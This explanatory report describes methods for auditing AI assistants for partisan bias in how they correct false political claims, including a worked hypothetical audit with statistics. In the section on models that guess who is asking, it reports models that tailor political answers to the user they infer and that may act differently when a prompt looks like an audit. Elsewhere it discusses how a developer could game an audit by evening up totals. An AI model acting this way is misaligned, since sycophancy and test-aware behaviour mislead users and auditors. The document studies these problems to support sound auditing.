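A companion study by the same three researchers, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), supports a less political explanation. A GPT model was best at rejecting false presuppositions when the AfD was one of the parties involved, and worse when the parties were politically similar. The scenario's probability also strongly affected its answers. A model may reject a falsehood about an extreme party more easily because the falsehood is less plausible.

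More importantly, these false claims were about a party's positions, and such claims don't clearly help either side. Telling a user that the AfD does support border controls could please its voters or alarm its opponents.

He and colleagues instead varied the chatbot's politics, and their right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate than their left-leaning one. That difference doesn't show whether either bot was more lenient toward falsehoods that favored its own side.

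Correction suppression could produce a partisan gap even if the model doesn't respond to a claim's politics. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B fully accepted 51.7% of premises with false numbers, but 28.2% of those that credited a statement or achievement to the wrong person. Suppose party A makes 80 false claims with false numbers and 20 misattributions, while party B makes 20 with false numbers and 80 misattributions. At those rates, the model would fully accept about 47 of A's claims and 33 of B's.

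The existing data can't show whether anything like this happens, because only 39 of Chen and colleagues' premises concern politics. Even if 20 favored one side and 19 the other, the margin of error on the difference between their correction rates could reach 31 percentage points.

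## How corrections are worded

An assistant that corrects both parties' false claims equally often can still treat the parties differently, for example by calling one claim false and saying that an equally false one lacks context. Media scholars have several ways to measure such differences in news, and auditors can adapt most of them. Corrections are easier to compare than news stories because they all have the same purpose, but they are much shorter, so an auditor has less text to score.

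### How researchers measure framing in news

The traditional method is to have people read articles and label them according to written rules. At least two coders label the same articles separately, and the researchers report how often they agree. Raw agreement can look impressive when one label is much more common than the others, so researchers often adjust it with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

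kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders sort 100 corrections into "harsh" and "mild." Each calls 20 of them harsh, and they agree on 84. If each had picked 20 at random, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Hand coding is slow, so some researchers use software to count words. The simplest programs use a list of positive and negative words. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, instead searched the Congressional Record for phrases that one party used much more than the other, such as "death tax" (Republicans) and "estate tax" (Democrats), and then counted those phrases in newspapers.

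An auditor could use the same idea to find the phrases that best distinguish corrections of party A from corrections of party B. If "baseless" appears in 24 of 200 corrections of A and 6 of 200 corrections of B, those 30 corrections are worth reading. The count alone doesn't show bias, since more of A's claims may have had no basis.

Language models can label whole articles in context. The Media Bias Detector, which also tracks the topics that publishers choose, uses GPT-4o to score each article from −5 to +5 on two scales. *Tone* is how positive or negative the article is overall. *Lean* is how far it aligns, openly or implicitly, with the views, policies or concerns of Republicans or Democrats. The model writes out its reasoning before scoring.

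Haider and colleagues had three doctoral students in communication check these labels on 50 articles. The students agreed with GPT-4o's analysis of tone 78% of the time and somewhat agreed another 15%. For lean, the figures were 73% and 13%. Other annotators checked the labels on the 2,190 sentences in those articles and accepted 97% of the tone labels.

As with the Detector's topic labels, the annotators saw the model's answer first, so these figures probably overstate how often people would choose the same labels on their own. High agreement on sentence tone is also easier to reach because most sentences in news articles are neutral.

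### Scoring a pair of corrections

The lean label doesn't work well for corrections. An accurate correction of a Republican politician will often look favorable to Democrats however politely the assistant words it, so an average lean score would mostly reflect whom the assistant corrects. Haider and colleagues also decided not to label the lean of single sentences because such ratings did not appear reliable, and many corrections are only a sentence or two long.

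Auditors do better to score specific features of the wording. Suppose a senator from party A says that unemployment in the state doubled last year, but it rose from 4% to 5%. A senator from party B says that the average rent doubled, but it rose from $1,200 to $1,500. Both senators claimed a 100% increase, and both real increases were 25%. Two users each paste one of these claims into a request for a newsletter item, and the assistant corrects both.

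- **Correction of A:** "This is false. Unemployment did not double last year. It was 4% in January and 5% in December, according to the state labor department. The senator is exaggerating to scare voters."
- **Correction of B:** "This claim lacks context. Rents did rise last year, from an average of $1,200 in January to $1,500 in December, which appears to be less than double."

All the figures are right, but the corrections score very differently.

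| Feature | Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of verdict | 0 = none, 1 = "lacks context," 2 = "misleading" or "exaggerated," 3 = "false" | 3 | 1 |
| Hedging | Number of expressions such as "appears" or "may" | 0 | 1 |
| Motive | 1 if it says why the speaker made the claim | 1 | 0 |
| True part granted | 1 if it says outright what the speaker got right | 0 | 1 |
| Length | Words | 31 | 27 |
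| Position | Share of the answer that comes before the correction | 0% | 75% |
| Sources | Number cited | 1 | 0 |

The first four features measure harshness fairly directly. An auditor could divide the verdict score by three and add one point each for not hedging, for giving a motive and for not acknowledging the true part of the claim. Correction A would then score 4 out of 4, and correction B would score 0.33. The equal weights are arbitrary, and an accusation about motive may hurt a politician far more than a missing "appears," so the auditor should also report each feature separately.

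Length and sources are harder to interpret, because a longer correction can be harsher or can explain more. A cited source makes a correction more useful to the reader and more damaging to the politician. Differences in length or sourcing therefore show unequal effort, but not necessarily hostility.

The position of a correction matters because some users will read only the start of an answer. Haider and colleagues found that headlines leaned more Republican on average than the articles under them, although the two matched in tone. A chat answer could similarly open by repeating the false claim and correct it further down, so auditors should score the opening separately.

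Coders will disagree about some of these scores. Correction A gives figures that show an increase, which a coder might count as granting the true part. The word "outright" is in the rule to settle such cases in advance. Hiding the party names from coders also helps, as long as the subject doesn't reveal them.

### Claims that are not equally false

The wording of a correction should reflect how wrong the claim is. A politician who invents a crime wave deserves a firmer verdict than one who rounds 46% up to half. Haider and colleagues list false balance, the even-handed presentation of clearly unequal views, as a separate form of framing bias. An assistant that said every claim "lacks context" would be consistent but often misleading.

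This objection rules out comparing the parties' overall averages, but not comparing claims that are about equally wrong. Suppose the assistant corrects 100 claims from party A and 100 from party B. Of A's claims, 70 are badly wrong and 30 slightly wrong, while 30 of B's are badly wrong and 70 slightly wrong.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Badly wrong claims | 70 | 30 |
| Slightly wrong claims | 30 | 70 |
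| **Even-handed assistant:** says "false" about | 90% of badly wrong, 20% of slightly wrong | 90% of badly wrong, 20% of slightly wrong |
| Total "false" verdicts | 63 + 6 = 69 | 27 + 14 = 41 |
| **Slanted assistant:** says "false" about | 70% of badly wrong, 20% of slightly wrong | 90% of badly wrong, 40% of slightly wrong |
| Total "false" verdicts | 49 + 6 = 55 | 27 + 28 = 55 |

Overall, the even-handed assistant uses "false" much more often for A's claims than for B's. The slanted assistant uses it equally often for both parties, even though at each level of severity it is 20 percentage points more likely to use the word for B's claims. Only comparing the parties within each severity row shows which assistant is slanted.

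The auditor therefore needs people who haven't seen the corrections to rate how wrong each claim is. Their ratings will be noisy, because professional fact-checkers often disagree about the same posts. Matched pairs like the two senators' claims reduce the problem because the size of the error can be calculated.

The degree of error can't justify every difference in wording. A claim can be badly wrong because the speaker misread a table, so an accusation of lying or scaremongering needs evidence beyond the error itself. If the assistant has such evidence about one senator but not the other, it may fairly word the two corrections differently.

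### How people on X rate AI-written notes

Li and Bakker's trial provides the best field evidence on how readers see AI wording. People who rate Community Notes can tick boxes to explain their ratings. On posts that had both AI and human notes, raters complained less often about the language of the AI notes.

| Box ticked | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| *By people who found the note at least somewhat helpful* | | |
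| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| *By people who found it unhelpful or only somewhat helpful* | | |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The complaint in the last row is about what the AI writer chose to correct rather than how it worded the correction. It often came up when the AI writer took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it.

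The AI notes were longer than the human ones (36 words on average, compared with 27), cited more links and were harder to read. They also scored as more negative on a standard word list (−0.279 compared with −0.086), although raters found them less argumentative. This may be partly because plain fact-checking words such as "false" count as negative. Auditors who use a general-purpose word list could therefore mistake a clear correction for a hostile one.

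Li and Bakker also estimated how the advantage of AI notes varied with the rater's politics, which they inferred from past ratings. They scored each rating as 0 for unhelpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 1 for helpful.

| Raters | Human notes: average share of ratings that were "helpful" | AI notes: same measure | Estimated advantage of AI notes, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 68.1% | 79.6% | 0.098 − 0.003 = 0.095 |
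| Neutral | 76.8% | 89.6% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 67.5% | 73.1% | 0.098 − 0.086 = 0.012 |

The estimates in the last column come from a model that accounts for differences between individual notes and raters. The adjustment for left-leaning raters (−0.003) was not statistically significant, but the one for right-leaning raters (−0.086) was. Li and Bakker's main model uses a continuous political scale, *r*, on which negative numbers are left-leaning:

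advantage of AI notes = 0.104 − 0.087 × *r* − 0.190 × *r*²

At *r* = −0.5 the advantage is 0.100, and at *r* = 0.5 it is 0.013, so the two models agree closely.

These coefficients measure how helpful people found the notes, not how neutral they found the language. Right-leaning raters may have disliked the wording, the sources or the choice of posts, or they may trust AI less, since X labels notes written by AI. The trial also compared AI notes with human ones, not notes on Republicans' posts with notes on Democrats' posts, so it doesn't show whether the AI notes treated the parties equally. An AI writer could be more polite than human writers to both parties and still be more polite to one party than the other.

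### Which news sources assistants cite

Source choice is part of framing because readers trust some outlets more than others. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers, and cited X itself in 4.2%, compared with 18.7% for human writers. The outlets it cited had somewhat better ratings for factual reporting, though the ratings covered only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of the human writers'. The developers had told the system to look for sources from across the political spectrum, so its choice of sources partly reflects that instruction.

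Findings conflict on which way assistants' sources lean politically. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) gave three models 12 statements about American politics, told them which were true, and asked them to support or refute each one. The models could draw on ten outlets, four left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and rarely the right-leaning outlets. The preference was less clear for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which seldom named any of the ten.

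The researchers then searched for the headlines the models had cited. They found nothing similar for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 complete citations or for 1,795 of Claude's 1,805. The models had therefore mostly made up headlines and attached newspapers' names to them, so the experiment provides little evidence about assistants that search the web.

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) tested models with web search in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked three assistants for the latest news on 24 topics and compared the outlets with those in Google News. GPT-4o mini returned an average of 11.1 different outlets per topic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 15.2, compared with 19.8 for Google News. The difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini's outlets leaned further right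 than Google's, Claude's slightly further right, and Gemini's modestly further left.

Minici and colleagues cite an audit that found a left-leaning bias in Google's choice of outlets, so "further right than Google News" doesn't necessarily mean right of center. The two studies also set different tasks, and developers have since replaced all the models involved. Neither study compared the sources an assistant used to correct one party with those it used to correct the other. An auditor needs that comparison because an assistant could use a balanced mix of sources overall while correcting Republicans with left-leaning newspapers and Democrats with government data.

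### Whether accurate wording can change opinions

Differences in framing matter partly because they can influence readers. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether factually accurate text can shift political views. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read one of four kinds of summary of two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

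| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A value of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The default summary's effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately.

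Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, so the first comparison can't show how slanted GPT-4o's default summaries were. The 0.31-point difference between the liberal and conservative versions after a single reading is clearer evidence about framing, since the same model wrote both. However, these were summaries of history, and a one-sentence correction gives a model far less room for emphasis.

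Changing individual words may not be enough to affect readers. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) showed opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal network, to Republicans. Replacing emotive words with milder ones did not change how trustworthy or complete the Republicans found the headlines, or how willing they were to consider the view presented. In a second experiment, a language model reframed the issue, and conservatives' ratings rose on all three measures without a backlash among liberals. This is a reason for auditors to give more weight to whether a correction acknowledges the true part of a claim or attributes a motive than to how many loaded words it contains.

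Feroz and Kunst also had six OpenAI models simulate the participants. The simulated participants responded strongly to the milder words, which had made no difference to the real ones. An auditor who uses a model to grade wording should therefore not assume that the differences it detects would affect readers.

One-sided wording could also make an assistant less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that models persuade people less when people think they are politically biased. Most people in its control group did not yet have strong opinions about the models' politics. If more people come to see an assistant as partisan, its accurate corrections may persuade fewer of them.

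### What the companies' tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a test of political bias that covers some of the same features. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, acting as the grader, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

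- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond factual disagreement
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasizing one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user didn't ask for one side
- **Political refusals:** declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason

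GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Charged liberal prompts made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could show bias.

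Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as requests for essays defending each party's health care policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model being tested refused.

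| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The ranking does not compare the models on quite equal terms, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any standing instructions. The grading is also less certain than the 92% agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on individual pairs suggests. If each called 90% of pairs even-handed, about the average in the table, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.56. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that some disagreement arose because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer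 sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Anthropic still reports on political bias, including in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It reported that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on a group of evaluations that included bias. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer scores from its own test.

Both tests measure much of how answers are framed. Anthropic's comparison of depth and evidence resembles the scores for length and sources, and its check for opposing views resembles the scores for hedging and acknowledging the true part of a claim. OpenAI's test can catch loaded language and one-sided emphasis in a single answer. But it excludes web search, so it can't show whether an assistant cites different outlets against different speakers.

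Neither test measures which false claims go uncorrected. OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage applies only to legitimate viewpoints, and a false statistic isn't one. Its definition of user invalidation leaves out factual disagreement. Suppose a model receives 50 prompts containing falsehoods that please the left and 50 containing falsehoods that please the right. It corrects 10 of the first group and 30 of the second, and answers the other 60 in calm, balanced prose without mentioning the errors. None of the five categories clearly covers that difference in corrections.

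Anthropic's test has a related gap. It grades whether the model treats two opposing requests alike, but not whether it corrects errors in them, so a model that accepted a falsehood from each side could get full marks. If only one request contained a false claim, a model that corrected it might lose marks for giving that side more caveats, even though the difference was justified.

An auditor could easily adapt the paired design by replacing the opposing opinions with matched falsehoods, like the claims about unemployment and rent, and placing them in ordinary writing tasks. The grader would first record whether the model corrected each falsehood, then score the wording only for pairs in which the model corrected both. Otherwise, a missing correction would count as the mildest possible wording, and the auditor could not distinguish it from a polite correction.

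## An audit worked through with numbers

This audit and its figures are invented for illustration. Any figures from real research appear with the study's name. The audit tests whether a chat assistant flags false claims that help party A more readily than comparable false claims that help party B.

### Building the claim pool

The audit team starts by drawing 10,000 factual statements at random from speeches, broadcasts and social media posts, giving statements with larger audiences a better chance of selection. Fact-checkers who can't see the speakers' names judge each statement and find that 900 are false. At 20 minutes per statement, the checking takes more than 3,300 hours.

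Downloading false claims from fact-checkers' archives would be much cheaper. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used an archive with 236,954 records, more than 75% of them rated false or misleading. But an archive contains only what fact-checkers chose to check and then published. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues note in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) that fact-checkers drop some investigations that are inconclusive or find nothing false. Archived claims are also an easy test for an assistant with web search, because fact-checkers have already published the answers.

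Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, measured how much an archive leaves out. They took 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumors that researchers had recorded on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections and searched for fact-checks of each one.

| Rumors | All | With a fact-check |
|---|---|---|
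| Right-leaning | 113 | 59 (52%) |
| Left-leaning | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| About obstacles to voting | 32 | 6 (19%) |
| About statistically improbable results | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The full list has about six right-leaning rumors for each left-leaning one, while the fact-checked part has about 15 for each. Wack and colleagues found limited evidence that partisanship itself influenced coverage once they accounted for the type of claim and other features. Fact-checkers seem to have preferred rumors that were easy to disprove. An auditor who used their archives would get a sample skewed toward such rumors, with only four left-leaning ones to test.

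The auditor also keeps only one version of each rumor, because ten versions provide little more information than one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly took one claim from each of 300 families of related claims.

### Sorting and matching the claims

The speaker's party doesn't always show which side a claim helps. Politicians sometimes make false claims that embarrass their own party, and many posts come from people with no known affiliation. Wack and colleagues had two experts label each rumor by the politics of most users promoting it. This method works for rumors with thousands of posts, but not for one sentence in a speech.

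In this audit, six coders, three from each party, read each claim without the speaker's name and say which party it helps. The auditor keeps the claims on which at least five agree: 520 that help party A and 310 that help party B. Some evidence suggests that politically mixed panels work. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans rated 207 news articles, and the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups correlated with professional fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. Those raters judged accuracy, not which party a claim helps, so the auditor should also report how often the coders agreed.

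The auditor then looks for a claim on the other side that matches each claim on three features:

- **Topic:** both claims fall under the same one of 12 subjects.
- **Reach:** neither claim had more than twice the other's audience.
- **Difficulty:** one public source can settle both claims, or both need several.

Coders also score each false claim's severity, but the auditor uses those scores in the analysis rather than for matching. People disagree about what makes a false claim serious, and matching on one definition would hide how much the result depends on that definition.

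Matching keeps 200 claims from each side and excludes 320 of A's and 110 of B's. If A made dozens of false claims about vaccines and B made none, matching would exclude all of A's vaccine claims. The auditor therefore also tests the unmatched claims and reports their flag rates separately.

The test set also needs true claims, say 100 from each party. When AlDahoul and Zaki gave commercial models PolitiFact claims with no information about the poster, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 68% to 70% of the true ones false. An assistant like that would have a high flag rate for both parties, but its flags would be little evidence that a claim was false.

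### Swapping the party

Next, the auditor tries to turn each of the 400 false claims into a counterfactual pair by changing the speaker's party. This works for a false claim about the unemployment rate, which a senator from either party could make. But few readers would believe that a Democratic leader had said gun laws cause crime, and an assistant might question that version because the quotation looks fake. Swaps also fail for claims about the speaker's own record, since changing the speaker can make a false claim true.

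AlDahoul and Zaki avoided these problems by leaving out first-person claims and adding party labels only to politically neutral ones.

People should check whether the altered versions are plausible. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), three annotators reviewed each of 100 altered pieces of evidence, and a majority judged 92 of them plausible. The share will probably be lower for party swaps. In this audit, 120 of the 400 claims remain after the check.

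### Running the test in three settings

The audit presents the same 400 false claims to the assistant in three ways. In the first, a user asks whether the claim is true. In the second, the claim is part of an ordinary task, such as writing a newsletter item, and the user gives no instruction about corrections. In the third, the assistant can flag up to 200 posts in a feed that mixes the 400 false posts with 1,600 true ones.

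| Setting | A's false claims flagged | B's false claims flagged | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 188 of 200 (94%) | 186 of 200 (93%) | 1 | −4 to 6 |
| Inside a task | 124 of 200 (62%) | 96 of 200 (48%) | 14 | 4 to 24 |
| Feed | 70 of 200 (35%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 10 | 1 to 19 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for these intervals. For the task setting:

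0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200) = 0.14 ± 0.097

The assistant recognizes both parties' false claims almost equally well when asked, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of the 14-point gap. But the interval is wide, running from 4 points, which users might not notice in daily use, to 24, which would be hard to miss.

The calculation assumes 200 independent claims on each side. If each side instead had 50 rumors in four versions each, and the assistant's responses to two versions of a rumor had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would grow from 9.7 to 15.3 points. The interval would then run from −1 to 29 points, and the auditor could no longer rule out chance. Miller found that allowing for related questions more than tripled the standard error on one reading test.

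In the task setting, the assistant flags 69 of the 120 claims in the counterfactual pairs when they are attributed to party A and 66 when they are attributed to party B. It flags only one version in 11 pairs, party A's in seven and party B's in four. The difference is 2.5 points, with an interval from −3 to 8. For claims that either party could make, the party label alone explains at most about half of the 14-point gap, and probably much less. The rest could come from differences in what the two parties claim.

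### How many claims an audit needs

An auditor should choose the number of claims according to the smallest gap worth finding. The usual target is 80% *power*, which means that if a gap of that size exists, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting it. Select Statistics uses this formula in its online calculator:

claims per side = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

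Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flag rates. If both are near 50% and the gap is 5 points, the audit needs 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 claims per side. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of claims needed. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 389 per group for detecting a 10-point gap, between 50% and 60%, which is about a quarter as many.

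With 200 claims per side, the audit has 80% power to detect a gap of 14 points but only about a 17% chance of detecting one of 5 points. If an audit of that size finds no significant gap, the developer can't fairly say the assistant treats the parties equally.

Asking about each claim several times is easier than finding new claims. In an example by Miller, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, taking four answers to each question instead of one halves the variance. The same reduction here would lower the requirement to about 780 claims a side. In Miller's example, repeats can't reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also adds uncertainty. Miller also advises against making the model's answers less random just to reduce noise, since that changes the behavior being tested.

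Testing many subgroups creates false alarms. If the auditor tests the 12 topics separately at the 5% level and the assistant is impartial on all of them, the chance of at least one "significant" gap is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Standard corrections allow for this by requiring stronger evidence for each gap. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied such a correction to a published comparison of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant.

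### How severity can reverse the result

The auditor now compares claims of similar severity. One group of coders has scored how far each claim is from the truth, and another has scored how much harm it could do. The table uses the same 400 claims and 220 flags from the task setting.

| | A's claims flagged | B's claims flagged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All claims** | 124 of 200 (62%) | 96 of 200 (48%) | +14 |
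| **Severity as distance from the truth** | | | |
| Badly wrong | 84 of 120 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | +10 |
| Slightly wrong | 40 of 80 (50%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | +10 |
| **Severity as potential harm** | | | |
| Serious | 112 of 160 (70%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | −10 |
| Minor | 12 of 40 (30%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | −10 |

Under the first definition, the gap shrinks from 14 points to 10. Under the second, it reverses, and the assistant is more likely to flag B's claims at both levels of harm. A's overall flag rate is still higher because 160 of its claims are potentially harmful, compared with 40 of B's, and the assistant flags such claims more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

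If the two levels count equally, the 95% interval runs from just above 0 to 20 points under the first definition and from −21 to 1 under the second. An auditor who saw these results before choosing a definition could report either a significant bias against A or weak, non-significant evidence of bias against B.

The auditor therefore has to choose the benchmark before the test. If the developer has promised to give priority to harmful claims, the second definition applies. The auditor should also write down in advance what counts as a partial correction, which claims to exclude, and how large a gap would matter. For *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before the main run and opened the answer key only after recording every result.

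A public plan could reveal the claims to the developer. The auditor can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file, and release the plan after the test. AlDahoul and Zaki made such fingerprints of their decision rules before each run, but didn't register them publicly.

### Models that guess who is asking

A model that adjusts its political answers to the user can also distort an audit. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* collected 30,990 responses from six models in April 2026. When the user gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of 500 opinion questions that divide Americans by party. The share rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

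The "no identity" condition was not neutral either. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. The models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time when asked which answer that person wanted.

These were opinion questions, so the effect on corrections could be smaller. But a long series of "Is this true?" questions probably looks like an audit, while a request for a newsletter item does not. The auditor can run each task with no stated identity, as a supporter of A and as a supporter of B. Suppose the gap is 14 points with no identity, 5 for A's supporters and 20 for B's. The auditor should report all three numbers, because real users include all three groups.

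Equal flag rates under neutral conditions can also hide uneven reactions to pressure. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two-way choices, such as which of two groups to save, and added short cues favoring one option or the other. On two of the three sets of questions, the models' choices shifted more easily in one direction in about 40% of the conditions that had looked neutral. In an audit of corrections, the cue could be a user saying they admire the speaker.

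### A slanted judge

With two chat settings, three kinds of user and four answers per claim, the audit produces 9,600 chat answers. The auditor will probably need a language model to decide which of them contain a correction, and that model can be biased as well.

Suppose the assistant corrects 55% of each party's claims. If the judge misses 5% of the corrections to party A's claims and 20% of the corrections to party B's, the measured flag rates will be 52% for A and 44% for B. The judge's errors account for the entire 8-point gap.

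To catch this, people should grade a sample of answers for each party with the party names hidden. If they find the same error rates, the auditor can divide each reported rate by the share of corrections the judge caught (0.52 ÷ 0.95 and 0.44 ÷ 0.80). This gives a correction rate of about 55% for both parties.

Partial corrections need the most attention. When Wack and Warren had Claude classify Grok's answers, Claude agreed with human coders on 96% to 97% of the answers that both called either true or false. Agreement was 74% across all four categories, which included mixed answers and refusals. If an assistant gave clear corrections to one party and vague ones to the other, most of the grading errors would be in the vague corrections.

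A second judge with different politics is a useful check. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeated its analysis with four other models that earlier research had placed at different points on the political spectrum. Their scores differed in the expected directions, but the main findings held with all four.

### Updates and three known pitfalls

Developers sometimes update a model in the middle of a test. If the auditor ran all of A's claims on Monday and all of B's on Friday, an update on Wednesday could create a gap or hide one. Mixing both parties' claims in random order avoids this, and repeating some early claims at the end shows whether anything has changed. A few answers will differ even without an update. AlDahoul and Zaki submitted the same requests to Claude models twice, and 96% to 97% of the verdicts matched.

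An auditor may also want to know whether an update made an assistant more biased. AlDahoul and Zaki describe three mistakes that produced false findings earlier in their own work on how training affects bias.

Training usually makes a model better at telling true claims from false ones, so AlDahoul and Zaki tested whether a bias had grown by more than that improvement would predict. To calculate this rescaled change, they multiplied the old gap by the improvement, a factor of about 2.5, and subtracted the result from the new gap. If the old gap is −4 points and the new one is −3, the plain change is −3 − (−4) = +1, but the rescaled change is −3 − (2.5 × −4) = +7. In one small model, the rescaled change in job bias was 0.069 on the study's scale, while the plain change was 0.011 and fell to −0.007 on new claims. AlDahoul and Zaki now recommend the plain change as the main result.

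They also found that training changes how irrelevant details affect models' responses. The effect of an emoji showing the poster's favorite color shifted by up to 0.029, as much as the effect of the poster's job. An auditor should include a few such details and take a change in the party gap seriously only if it is clearly larger than the changes these details produce.

Finally, a test can stop working without any obvious sign. Five of the 11 models AlDahoul and Zaki tried failed a basic check, in some cases because the model could barely tell true claims from false ones, yet the results looked plausible. A *positive control* guards against this by including a difference that any working test should detect. Theirs used posters who had two earlier posts rated false. The one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed in response, although the same models' numerical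 ratings did. If those verdicts had shown no party gap, that would have been little evidence that none existed. For the imaginary audit, a good control is a request that asks the assistant to correct any errors, which should raise the flag rate sharply.

### Evening up the totals

A developer who knows that auditors compare overall flag rates can close the gap without treating the parties more equally. The assistant in the example flagged 124 of A's claims and 96 of B's. If the developer makes it flag 28 more of B's slightly wrong claims, both totals become 124.

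| | A's claims flagged | B's claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Badly wrong | 84 of 120 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Slightly wrong | 40 of 80 (50%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |
| All claims | 124 of 200 (62%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |

The assistant is still less likely to correct B's worst claims, and B's supporters now have to put up with corrections of rounding errors. The developer could also make the totals equal by dropping 28 accurate corrections of A.

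There are plenty of trivial claims to use. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 pieces of false content that were or may have been AI-generated, and judged that 66 had little or no potential for harm. In 19 cases the topic was unimportant, and in 17 the claim was only narrowly inaccurate. A developer could also aim for equal totals without bad motives. According to Greene and colleagues, PolitiFact's founder says the organization tries to balance its checks across parties.

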